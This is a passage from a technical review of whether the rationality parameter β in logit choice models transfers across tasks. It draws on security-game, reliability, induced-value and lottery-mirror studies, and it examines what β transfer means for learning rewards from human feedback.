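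| Defender's assumption | Time spent guarding gate 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker | 61% | 2.78 points |
| β = 0.76 | 66% | 2.67 points |
| β = 0.38 (correct) | 69% | 2.66 points |

Assuming twice the true β raises the defender's average loss by about 0.01 points, because small changes near the best defence hardly affect that loss. A learner that made the same mistake while inferring a reward would estimate the payoff gap at half its true size. This is one invented game, and β could matter more in others, but the defender's earnings are a weak test of whether β stayed the same.

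The experiments also suggest that adding β alone doesn't fully correct the model of a perfectly rational attacker. Yang and colleagues tested a version in which the least protected gate attracts extra attacks regardless of its payoff, much like the bonus for focal options in Kovach and Tserenjigmid's model. In some situations, defences based on this version did significantly better than those based on the standard logit rule.

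*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes another variant, which replaces the average payoff with a subjective utility. When researchers fit the weights in this utility to attackers' choices, they can't separate β from the weights, so they have no separate estimate of β to carry over to another model.

*Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies the logit rule to cyberattacks, where a defender tries to deceive attackers. In its case study, planning for imperfect attackers made the defence more robust to wrong assumptions about them, with little loss in performance. The paper takes its value of β from physical-security research and proposes estimating β from real cyberattacks instead. Reward learning needs this kind of transfer, but the study assumes that β carries over without testing it.

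### Forecasting how well a fitted model will transfer

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to measure how well a fitted model works elsewhere. It calls each source of data, such as one group of participants or one experiment, a domain. The researchers fit a model in one domain and use it unchanged in another, and the transfer error is its average prediction error in the second domain.

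Some domains are harder to predict than others, so they also calculate a normalised transfer error, which is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the compared models achieves when fitted directly to the second domain. A value of 1 means that the transferred model does as well as the best of those directly fitted models.

Andrews and colleagues then forecast the transfer error in a domain nobody has observed yet. With data from 44 domains, the steps are:

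1. Fit the model in one domain and measure its error in each of the other 43.
2. Repeat this for every domain, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the forecast interval.

The interval covers 90% of the observed errors, but Andrews and colleagues guarantee only an 81% chance that it contains the error in a new domain. They treat the new domain as equally likely to be any of 45 domains. Of the possible pairs of one domain for fitting and another for testing, 43/45 leave out the new one. The guarantee is therefore 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 81%. It holds for any model, but only if the new domain comes from the same process as the others.

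They applied this to certainty equivalents, the sure amounts of money that people consider as good as a lottery, using data from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. They compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods that don't assume any theory of choice. The economic models were expected utility, which allows for risk aversion, and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to misjudge probabilities.

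When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same group, the flexible methods had lower errors in 38 of the 44 groups. Cumulative prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than that of a random forest, one of the flexible methods.

The economic models were more reliable across groups. The forecast interval for the normalised transfer error was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The intervals overlap, so the random forest often predicts as well, but its worst errors are much larger.

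This study tests a way of judging transfer. It does not test β, because its economic models predict one amount for each lottery and have no parameter for the noise in people's answers.

### Held-out tasks and new kinds of task

Much of the difference between the economic models and the flexible methods came from changes in the lotteries rather than in the people. One of the 14 papers covered 30 countries and used the same lotteries in nearly all of them. When Andrews and colleagues compared only these 30 country samples, the forecast intervals for the transfer error were almost identical for all the models. The flexible methods did worse when the new domain contained lotteries unlike those used for fitting.

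The random forest did worst when it was trained on one of three domains in which every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. Its error in the new domain was then typically about 5.5 times that of cumulative prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times otherwise. Similarly, a calibration task with one fixed payoff gap can't show whether the same β works at other gaps.

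Wright and Leyton-Brown, and Zhu and colleagues, held out games at random. These games came from the same experiments or computer program as the ones used for fitting, so the tests measured whether β works on more tasks of the same kind. This is easy to confuse with testing β on a new kind of task, which would mean fitting it to one kind, such as choices between sums of money, and scoring it on another, such as choices between written summaries.

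Calibrating for human feedback requires β to transfer to a new kind of task. A calibrated β will probably work less well there than an 82% score on held-out games suggests, because the task requires a different skill and may also involve different people and payoffs.

Andrews and colleagues note that their method also works for parameter estimates. To forecast the error in a transferred β, a researcher could estimate β on many known-payoff tasks, calculate the ratio between the estimates for every pair of tasks, and take the middle 90% of these ratios as the interval. By the formula above, even an interval from the smallest ratio to the largest needs about 20 tasks for an 80% guarantee.

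The calibration tasks would also have to resemble the target tasks. Andrews and colleagues extend their guarantee to new domains that come from a somewhat different process. With 44 domains, if any kind of domain could be up to twice or half as common among the targets as in the observed data, the guarantee falls from 81% to 70% and the interval may have to be wider. The guarantee keeps falling as the allowed difference grows. If the calibration tasks contain only sums of money, no finite limit on the difference would cover judgements of summaries, so the method guarantees nothing about them.

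## Whether a person who is precise on one task is precise on another

A calibration task with sums of money may give the wrong β for judging summaries and still identify the more careful people. That would often be enough for a learner that combines several people's choices, since it needs only the ratios between their βs to weight them. But the ratios carry over only if people who are more precise than average on the calibration task are also more precise than average on the target task. Rogers and colleagues used 17 games, and 17 choices are too few to estimate one student's β, so their data can't show whether this is true.

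### The same task on another day

If a person's β changes from one week to the next on the same task, it is unlikely to carry over to a different one. Researchers check whether β is stable by giving people the same task twice and correlating the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps their position relative to the others, and 0 means the first session gives no information about the second.

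Most of this evidence comes from research on mental health, and many of the tasks require people to learn the payoffs from experience. In a bandit task, for example, a person chooses repeatedly between options and can learn each option's chance of a reward only by trying it. After every outcome, the researcher's model updates its estimates of what the options are worth to the person and applies the logit rule to them.

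In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people in the United Kingdom five decision tasks, and 115 of them repeated the tasks 14 days later. The model parameters had an average correlation of 0.43 between sessions, or 0.64 when the researchers fitted both sessions in one model that allows for the imprecision of each estimate. In one task, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero by either method.

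For β alone, the results depend on the task:

- *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* puts the correlations from earlier gambling studies at about 0.30 to 0.60.
- In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, decision noise had a reliability of 0.56, better than most of the model's other parameters.
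- *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* retested people on three bandit tasks after six weeks. The strength with which estimated values guided their choices had a reliability of 0.47 on two of the tasks and 0.11 on the third.

Some of the change between sessions is real. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* uses a task in which people learn when to respond and when to hold back. Their sensitivity to rewards and punishments, which plays the role of β, almost tripled between the first session and one three days later, then levelled off. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, people did seven tasks over 12 weeks, and many of the fitted parameters changed with practice and mood. The low reliability on the go/no-go task suggests that practice didn't raise everyone's sensitivity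 by the same factor, which would have left the ratios between people unchanged.

Even so, an individual estimate can help predict a person's choices on the same task. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making*, 30 people chose how much effort to make for a reward in two sessions about seven days apart. Parameters fitted to a person's choices in one session predicted their choices in the other better than the group's parameters did.

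### What too few choices do to a correlation

Estimates of a person's β would differ between sessions even if β itself stayed the same, because each estimate comes from a limited number of choices. This variation is easiest to calculate with log β, since equal steps in log β are equal ratios of β.

Suppose the average person has β = 0.69 and answers questions with a 2-point gap, so they are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that log β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, which means that someone one standard deviation above average is 1.65 times as precise. By the formula from the first section, 20 choices give log β with a standard error of 0.40, nearly as large as the real spread between people. Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences:

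reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.16) = 0.61

This is also the correlation to expect between two sessions if nobody's β changes. When a researcher compares two tasks, imprecision on both of them lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability on one task × reliability on the other)

| Choices on each task | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
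|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The row for 10 choices is optimistic because someone who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all 10 right, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate of β.

Learning tasks need more choices than this because β is hard to separate from the learning rate, which is how much each outcome changes a person's estimates. A person who reacts strongly to every outcome but follows the estimates loosely can make much the same choices as one who reacts weakly and follows them closely. With few choices, a researcher can't tell these two people apart by fitting the model.

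Questions give little information about β if they are very easy or if the options have equal payoffs, in which case everyone chooses at random. Under the logit rule, a choice is most informative about log β when the person has a 92% chance of being right, and it then provides about 40% more information than at 80%. An experimenter can adjust the payoff gaps for each person during calibration.

### The same people on different tasks

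Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session:

- In the butterfly task, people learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. Correct choices earned a reward 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%.
- In the box task, one of two boxes contained gold coins, and the coins moved to the other box without warning.
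- In the button task, people learned which of three buttons went with each picture. Every correct choice earned a reward, and no wrong one did.

Noise falls with age in all three tasks, which by itself makes people's noise on different tasks look related. After adjusting for age, Eckstein and colleagues found that noise on the butterfly task predicted noise on the box task with a coefficient of 0.28 and on the button task with a coefficient of 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Between the box and button tasks, the coefficient was 0.04, which is not statistically significant. The butterfly task shares more features with each of the other two than they share with each other, so noise seems to carry over only between tasks that are similar enough.

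To find out how much imprecise estimates had weakened the correlations, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who kept the same parameters on every task and analysed their choices in the same way. The real correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones for two of the three pairs of tasks, but not for the butterfly and button tasks, so imprecision could explain the weak relationship between those two.

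The average noise level, measured as 1/β, also differed between the tasks, and was 3.5 times as high on the box task (0.33) as on the butterfly task (0.095). Absolute noise levels differed more between tasks than between people on the same task, as in the games that Rogers and colleagues studied.

Differences between people may be more consistent when a task changes less. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) compares two versions of a learning task with different physical demands. People's choices shifted between the versions, but the pattern of differences between people persisted.

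Pike and colleagues also compared β across their tasks, which people completed in one session of about 70 minutes. The strongest correlation, between two tasks in which people learned which options paid best, was 0.23. Fitting both tasks in one model that allows for imprecision raised it to 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.43. Because this was the strongest of several pairs, a researcher should expect a weaker correlation between two tasks picked in advance.

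The choice rule can also affect how strongly precision correlates across tasks. *Choice Stochasticity and Cognitive Imprecision Across Value Tasks* (Haeffner, Barretto-Garcia and Lopez-Guzman, 2024) analysed 42 adults who chose between $5 for certain and a lottery in one task, and between a smaller sum now and a larger one later in the other. Under the logit rule, which uses the difference between the options' values, people's βs on the two tasks correlated at 0.65. Under a rule that uses the ratio instead, the correlation was 0.31, and with 42 people its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.56.

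Part of the higher figure may come from the units in which utility is measured. Haeffner and colleagues convert a sum of money x into a utility of x^α, where α describes a person's attitude to risk. To someone with α = 1, $20 is worth 15 units more than $5. To someone with α = 0.5, it is worth only 2.2 units more, so describing the same choices takes a β almost seven times as high. If a person's α is similar on both tasks, this raises or lowers both βs together, even when everyone is equally careful. Under the ratio rule, the same difference in α changes the fitted noise only by a factor of two. Consistent with this, β and α had a correlation of −0.88 under the logit rule.

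Precision can also be measured without fitting β. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) score people by how far their budgets would have to shrink before their choices stopped contradicting each other. They asked 302 supermarket customers in southern China to divide a budget 22 times in each of three tasks. Scores for dividing money between two risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with those for dividing money between oneself and a stranger, and at 0.31 with those for dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores on the last two tasks correlated at 0.25. Chen, Liu and colleagues also used data that other researchers had collected to calculate a correlation of 0.51 between scores for choices about risk and scores for choices about when to receive money.

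All of those choices took place in experiments with similar screens. Chen and colleagues scored 1,055 other customers on the risk task and on two years of their meat and vegetable purchases, and found no correlation between the two scores. But the supermarket scores are poor measurements, because customers' scores for one two-year period correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores for another. A true correlation of 0.3 between the risk task and supermarket scores would therefore appear as roughly 0.1, so the result is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one.

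A person's level of noise may also vary from task to task. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, find that noise depends on how demanding and how worthwhile effort is on each choice. Someone who finds arithmetic easy and reading tiring could therefore be among the most precise people on sums of money but among the least precise on summaries.

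### Predicting one person's β from another task

Suppose log β correlates at 0.3 between the calibration task and the target task and varies equally on both. A person's β on the calibration task is four times the average. The best prediction for the target task isn't four times the average there, but

4^0.3 = 1.5 times the average

A person's predicted precision on the target task is usually closer to the group average than their precision on the calibration task, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. A person can score far above average on the calibration task because they are careful in general, good at that particular task, or lucky, and only their general carefulness helps them on the target task. If the correlation between tasks is 0.3 and log β has the same standard deviation on both, a person's predicted distance from the average on the target task is 30% of their distance on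 the calibration task, measured in log β. If the standard deviation were half as large on the target task, the figure would be 15%.

A researcher could instead use the person's calibrated β unchanged, or ignore the individual calibration and use the group average for everyone. The table shows the typical factor by which each prediction is wrong, assuming that log β has a standard deviation of 0.5 and that the average β is the same on both tasks:

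| Correlation between tasks | Person's own β | Group average | Shrunk β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.81 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

When the correlation between two tasks is below 0.5, applying a person's own β from one task to the other is worse than using the group average. Nearly all the correlations between different tasks in these studies are below 0.5. Shrinking each person's β toward the group average never does worse than the group average itself, but at a correlation of 0.3 it reduces the typical error only from a factor of 1.65 to 1.61, which hardly justifies a calibration session for each person.

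These figures hold only if the average β on the target task is known. If the average shifts by a factor of 3.5, as it did between the box and butterfly tasks, the resulting error is larger than any in the table, and shrinkage can't correct it.

Some correlations, such as the 0.35 that Pike and colleagues report, already allow for imprecise estimates. They apply to a person's real β on the calibration task, so a researcher has to estimate that first. If someone appears four times as precise as average after 20 choices, and reliability is 0.61, the best guess of their real β on that task is 4^0.61, or 2.3 times the average. The prediction for the target task is then 2.3^0.35, or 1.3 times the average. Hierarchical models, which estimate everyone's parameters together, make the first of these corrections automatically. For example, *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024)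 fits such a model to 300 people's choices, pulling each person's estimates towards the group mean. A researcher who starts from such estimates shouldn't correct them for luck again.

Shrinkage can reverse what a learner concludes from a group. In the earlier example, a careful person with β = 2 picked A, two people with β = 0.69 picked B, and the learner concluded that A was better. Suppose those values come from a calibration task and the two less careful people are average. The careful person's β is 2.9 times theirs on that task, but with a correlation of 0.3 it should count as only 1.4 times theirs on the target task. The learner would then conclude that B was better. It would still favour A only if the correlation were above about 0.65.

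### Calibrating on several tasks

If one task is a poor guide to a person's precision, an average over several should be better, because the peculiarities of each task partly cancel out. Suppose log β correlates at 0.3 between any two tasks, including the target task. The average over k calibration tasks then correlates with the target task at

0.3 × √k / √(1 + 0.3 × (k − 1))

This gives 0.44 for four tasks and 0.49 for ten. The value can't exceed 0.55 however many tasks there are, because part of a person's precision on the target task is specific to that task.

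In a 2017 study, Frey and colleagues gave people 39 measures of risk taking. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlations were between 0.08 and 0.20 for measures of the same type, such as two behavioural tasks, and between 0.03 and 0.13 for measures of different types. Yet in a statistical model of all 39, a general tendency to take risks accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that scores for this general tendency had a reliability of 0.85 among 109 people retested after six months, while many of the individual behavioural tasks were much less reliable.

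The general score draws on questionnaires as well as tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people and found that behavioural tasks were considerably less stable over time than questionnaires about people's own attitudes and habits. Choices between lotteries also needed a separate factor in the model of the 39 measures, which suggests that much of what determines them is specific to lotteries. A general score for precision would have to come from choices alone, and Pike and colleagues only partly succeeded in finding one. Their analysis of the first session grouped several of the β-like parameters together, but on the retest data this grouping fitted no better than grouping the parameters by task, and neither fitted well.

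## Known-value versions of choices people normally make by taste

Eckstein and colleagues found that the noise in people's choices carried over between learning tasks only when the tasks were similar enough. A researcher could therefore build the calibration task from the target task, keeping the question format but replacing people's private tastes with values that the experimenter pays. Economists already run experiments like this, mostly to find out how far they can trust surveys about taste.

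### Products replaced by tokens

Many of these surveys are choice experiments. People pick between products that differ in several features, usually including price, and a logit model fitted to their picks estimates how much each feature is worth to them. Researchers often use the method to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner water, so they have no market price to check the estimates against.

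An induced-value version replaces the products with tokens. In one design, each feature of a token earns the participant an amount in pounds, and the token's price comes off the total:

| Feature | Value in pounds |
|---|---|
| Size | small 0.50, medium 2.50, large 4.00 |
| Colour | red 1.00, yellow 1.50, blue 2.00 |
| Shape | circle 1.50, triangle 3.00, square 6.00 |
| Price | minus 2.00, 3.00 or 4.00 |

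A small red square priced at £4 earns 0.50 + 1.00 + 6.00 − 4.00 = £3.50. A large blue circle priced at £3 earns 4.00 + 2.00 + 1.50 − 3.00 = £4.50. The circle earns £1 more, so someone with β = 0.69 per pound will choose it 67% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how well people do on such questions. In *Incentive compatibility tests of choice experiment value elicitation questions*, Collins and Vossler (2009) found that few choices went against the assigned values. In *Are choice experiments reliable*, Luchini and Watson (2014) concluded that participants failed to choose the tokens that paid them most. Both results are compatible with the same β, because the share of correct choices also depends on how far apart the payoffs are.

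Luchini and Watson found little evidence that paying participants, or making the choices more salient, raised the share of correct answers. Other researchers have found the fewest correct choices when none of the options could lead to a real purchase, but no clear difference between when a third of them could and when all of them could. They have also linked choices to how well participants understand the procedure and how long they examine the options. If poor understanding causes most of the errors, β measures how clear the instructions are and would change with different instructions.

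Collins and Vossler also detected a modest bias towards the status quo option, which leaves things as they are. A plain logit fit counts part of this bias as noise, so its β will be too low for a target task with no status quo option. The same problem arises with the preference for the top of the screen that Hoelzemann and colleagues found.

Cerroni, Watson and Macdiarmid, in *Preferences for healthy and environmentally sustainable food*, use both induced-value experiments and experiments on people's own food preferences to test whether auctions and choice experiments measure the same values. In the induced-value experiments, researchers can check each method against known values, but in the food preference experiments they can only see whether the two methods agree, because nobody knows what the food is worth to each participant.

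### Testing whether two sets of choices are equally noisy

Testing whether β transfers from tokens to food requires comparing the noise in two sets of choices, and marketing researchers have a standard test for this. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, start from the fact that each weight in a logit model is a taste multiplied by β, so two groups with identical tastes will have different weights if one is noisier.

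The differences follow a pattern, however. Suppose a model estimates these weights from people's choices between foods:

| Feature | First group | Second group, if only the noise differs | Second group, if tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Local | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Each extra dollar of price | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

In the third column every weight is half of the first group's, which is what we would expect if β had halved. No single factor turns the first group's weights into those in the last column. The test makes this comparison formal:

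1. Fit the model to each group separately and add the two log-likelihoods. Suppose the total is −1,240.
2. Fit both groups together with the same tastes, but let β in the second group differ by some factor. Suppose this gives −1,241.5. Twice the drop is 3. The separate fits used six weights and the joint fit uses three weights and one factor, so the drop has two degrees of freedom, and a value below 5.99 gives no reason to reject equal tastes.
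3. Fit both groups again with the same tastes and the same β. If this gives −1,250, twice the further drop is 17, far above the threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, so the groups differ in noise.

If step 2 rejects equal tastes, the researcher has to stop, because a difference in weights could then come from tastes, noise or both. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models that explain differences in noise by the characteristics of the person or the task, but these also assume the same underlying preferences. They also cite Hess and Rose's warning that tastes and noise may remain hard to separate even in models that let both vary.

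The test works best when the same people answer the same questions twice. Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, gave people the same questionnaire about a real product twice, two weeks apart, with real money at stake, and tested for changes in both preferences and noise. They found very good agreement in choices and preferences between the two rounds. It is plausible that people's tastes stayed the same, since only two weeks had passed.

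The condition fails between tokens and food because the experimenter decided that blue is worth £2, and participants don't bring that value to a choice between foods. Only price could have the same value in both tasks. If people pay real money, and a pound matters equally to them in both tasks, the weight on price is −β per pound in each, so the ratio of the two weights shows how much β has changed. This would be a clean test of transfer, but it requires measuring β on the target task, which makes the calibration unnecessary. The test also assumes that people don't read a high price as a sign of quality, which they might do with food but not with tokens.

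### Correcting what people say they would pay

People tend to name a higher price when no money will change hands, which economists call hypothetical bias. Economists have also tried to estimate a correction for this bias on one good and apply it to another. List and Shogren (1998), in *Calibration of the Difference between Actual and Hypothetical Valuations in a Field Experiment*, compared hypothetical and real bids for sports cards. Fox, Shogren and colleagues (1998), in *CVM-X*, used laboratory auctions to correct survey answers about irradiated pork. Both studies suggested that the right correction depends on the good, so a factor estimated on one product may be wrong for another.

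These studies give reason for caution about carrying numbers between tasks, but they concern bias, not noise. Someone who always says $30 and always pays $20 has a large bias and no noise. β also cancels out of the prices that a choice experiment estimates. In the table above, the first group's value for organic food is 0.8/1.2, or about 67 cents, and the noisier group's is 0.4/0.6, which is the same. A poor correction for hypothetical bias therefore doesn't show that β would transfer poorly.

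### Lotteries and their riskless mirrors

The closest pairing of a taste-based choice with a known-value version concerns risk. How much someone would pay for a 10% chance of $25 normally depends on how they feel about risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) uses a version of this choice in which the answer is not a matter of taste.

Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is a certain $22.50 in this example. The boxes and the screen were nearly identical in both versions. To measure how much someone valued a set of boxes, Oprea had them choose between it and a sure amount that rose by $1 in each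 row of a list, and recorded where they switched. Each person valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with the order of the two blocks chosen at random.

Most people overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and the pattern reverses for losses. They also tend to turn down even bets unless the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, describes both patterns. Oprea found them in the lotteries, as expected, but also in the mirrors, where any answer other than the average payoff loses money:

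| Sample | Over- and undervaluing, in mirrors relative to lotteries | Dislike of losses, in mirrors relative to lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants (184) | 97% as strong | 80% as strong |
| Students with five times the stakes (113) | 82% as strong | 54% as strong |

People who showed the patterns strongly in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62, and the overall sizes of their deviations correlated at 0.68. These correlations are higher than nearly all those between different tasks in the studies of individual precision, but here the two tasks differed only in the payment rule and took place in one session. Making the arithmetic easier, with 4 boxes instead of 100, had little effect. Oprea believes that people use the same shortcuts on both versions because working out what the options are worth takes effort, and that much of what looks like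 a taste for or against risk is therefore a mistake.

### Whether participants understood the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu re-analysed the data and concluded instead that the similarity came largely from the 75% of participants who made at least one error on the comprehension questions (summarised in Wu, 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*). The remaining 25% mostly valued the mirrors at their average payoff and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

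Simonsohn describes further evidence of confusion on his research-methods blog, Data Colada. About 21% of Oprea's participants valued 10 boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of $25, compared with about 3% who made the equivalent error in earlier experiments. Even participants who made no comprehension errors did so 12.4% of the time. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* puts the share who undervalued the 90 boxes in this way at 55%, a gap so large that the two analyses must measure the failure differently. The comment also attributes most of the errors on mirrors to the participants who failed this check.

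Careless answers can produce the patterns that Oprea found, because the list of sure amounts is bounded at both ends. Suppose four in five participants value every mirror correctly and the fifth picks a row at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The mean value of the mirror worth $2.50 is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and the mean for the one worth $22.50 is $20.50. On average, the group appears to overvalue the small amount and undervalue the large one, although the median participant makes no mistake. If the same people are careless on the lotteries, their errors on the two tasks will also be correlated. Under the logit rule, a low β would have the same effect on such a list, so the apparent bias may be partly noise.

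Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of every mirror still differs from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries is about as strong as before. About 75% of this group's valuation errors were in that direction, for both mirrors and lotteries.

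He also disputes that the comprehension questions measure confusion. They were meant to teach the payment rule, and participants could retry each one until they got it right. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. People who made more errors in training also deviated more on the lotteries, which he takes as a sign of low effort.

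Carelessness explains the means more easily than the 75%. But random answers on a mirror worth $2.50 will mostly be too high, because most of the list lies above $2.50, so even the 75% fits a mixture of careful and careless people. Choices between two options are a better test, since random answers there pull the shares towards 50% and can't produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Wu ran 30 such choices in *No smoke with mirrors*. Simonsohn reports that participants took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which two-option choices were nearly identical for mirrors and lotteries.

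*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough check so far, with several experiments and more than 4,000 people. In the risky tasks, participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. In the risk-free tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, shown as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. Participants also filled in a table for each bag with the chance of drawing each ticket and what it paid, so the researchers could identify which choices each person had misread.

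When people understood the payoffs, the similarity between the two kinds of task mostly disappeared. They still chose the safe option about 75% of the time in the risky tasks, but this preference shrank sharply in the risk-free ones. This supports the critics, although the experiment used different displays from Oprea's. Separate treatments that emphasised the absence of risk led to the same conclusion.

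A substantial share of the mistakes in the risk-free tasks came from people who showed they understood the payoffs by filling in the tables correctly, then chose the smaller of two certain payments. Known-value tasks can therefore measure some noise that doesn't come from confusion about the payoffs.

### What to carry over from a mirror to a lottery

The two readings have different consequences for someone who calibrates β on mirrors and uses it to infer how much people value lotteries. Suppose a participant values a 90% chance of $25 at $19, which is $3.50 below the average payoff.

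If Oprea is right, the participant would probably value the mirror at about $19 too, and the $3.50 shortfall would be a mistake in both cases. Calibrating β wouldn't correct it, because β describes how widely answers scatter, not whether they centre on the right value. The learner would still conclude that the lottery is worth $19 to the participant, whose considered value may be close to $22.50. To correct this, the learner would have to carry over the size and direction of the error as well as β.

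According to the critics, a participant who understands the task values the mirror at $22.50 and the lottery at $19, and the difference reflects a real dislike of risk. The calibration gives a high β, and a learner that uses it will correctly attribute the $19 to taste. If a participant misunderstood the mirrors, the calibrated β will be too low for ordinary lotteries, which people seem to find less confusing.

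Oprea adds a reason the calibration could err in the opposite direction. He cites an experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which overbidding was 20 percentage points less common when they removed the risk from a bidding task. In a second task, the difference was about 8 points. If risk makes a problem harder to think through, people will be more precise on a riskless version than on the original, by an amount that varies with the task.

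Calibrating on the lotteries themselves, with average payoffs as the known values, would make caution look like noise, as in Holt and Laury's experiment. In Bernheim and colleagues' risky tasks, the safe option had the higher average payoff half the time, so someone who always took it would have an estimated β of 0 despite being consistent. The risk-free version avoids this, since nobody would prefer the smaller of two certain amounts.

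Self-reported confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of each choice and, in follow-up experiments, why they weren't fully sure. Many had no doubts about how they had decided, but worried that a gamble wouldn't pay off or found the options about equally good. The meaning of low confidence also varied considerably between risky and risk-free tasks, so a learner can't use known-value tasks to work out how much to discount an unconfident answer about a matter of taste.

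### Working out what one wants

A participant choosing between tokens has to read the table, add up the values and compare the totals. Someone choosing between two foods, or two summaries, also has to work out how much they care about each feature. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, list both difficulties among the reasons people may be unsure of their best decision. People may not know their own preferences, or may not know how to combine the parts of a problem into a choice. A known-value version removes the uncertainty about preferences, but participants still have to combine the parts.

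Suppose errors in adding and comparing produce β = 0.69 on the tokens. If people's uncertainty about their own tastes adds a separate error twice as large, the combined error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 times the original, and β on the real products is roughly 0.31. A learner that used 0.69 would infer differences in value between products that are less than half their true size. Asking more token questions would not reveal this, because the error from uncertain tastes never occurs on them.

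An experimenter can make the assigned values uncertain, as Vossler and McKee did in some treatments of *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*. Participants then don't know exactly what an option is worth, but the experimenter's instructions determine how uncertain they are. To imitate people's uncertainty about their own tastes, the experimenter would need to know how large that uncertainty is on the target task. Some people could even choose less consistently in the known-value version, because they would rush through a table of tokens but think carefully about what to eat.

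## Experiments that calibrate people and then infer a hidden reward

Researchers can use a known-value copy of a taste-based choice to measure how noisy people are on the copy, but a learner needs β for unknown rewards. To test the whole procedure, researchers can estimate β from a person's choices on some rewards, ask the person to pursue another known reward that is hidden from the learner, and check how well the learner recovers it. Ghosal and colleagues, who had objected to the habit of leaving β at 1, ran this test directly, first on simulated people and then on seven real ones.

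### Twenty calibration responses and one hidden reward

The simulated people move across a grid of 10 by 10 coloured tiles towards a goal in the corner. A reward function gives each of the four colours a number, such as 0.5 for two of them and −0.5 for the other two, and the learner has to work out the numbers. People can give three types of feedback, each with its own version of the logit rule:

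- In a comparison, the person picks one of two routes. The payoff of each route is its total reward.
- In a demonstration, the person moves through the grid, and every step is a choice between the available moves. The payoff of a move is its immediate reward plus the value of the position it leads to. The probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps.
- In a stop command, the person looks at a planned route and picks the moment to halt it. The payoff of each moment is the reward collected by then.

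For the stop command, the rule is

P(stop at step t) = exp(β × reward up to step t) / Σₖ exp(β × reward up to step k)

Suppose a route earns 1 point, then 2 points, then loses 5, so the running total starts at 0 and becomes 1, 3 and then −2. A person with β = 0.69 stops the route at the best moment, after the second step, 71% of the time.

Each simulated test had four steps:

1. The person gave 5 responses for each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards, which the learner knew.
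2. The learner found the β that made these 20 responses most probable.
3. The person gave 5 responses for a hidden reward. The learner held β fixed and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about 1,000 candidate rewards.
4. The learner averaged the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and found the best behaviour under that average.

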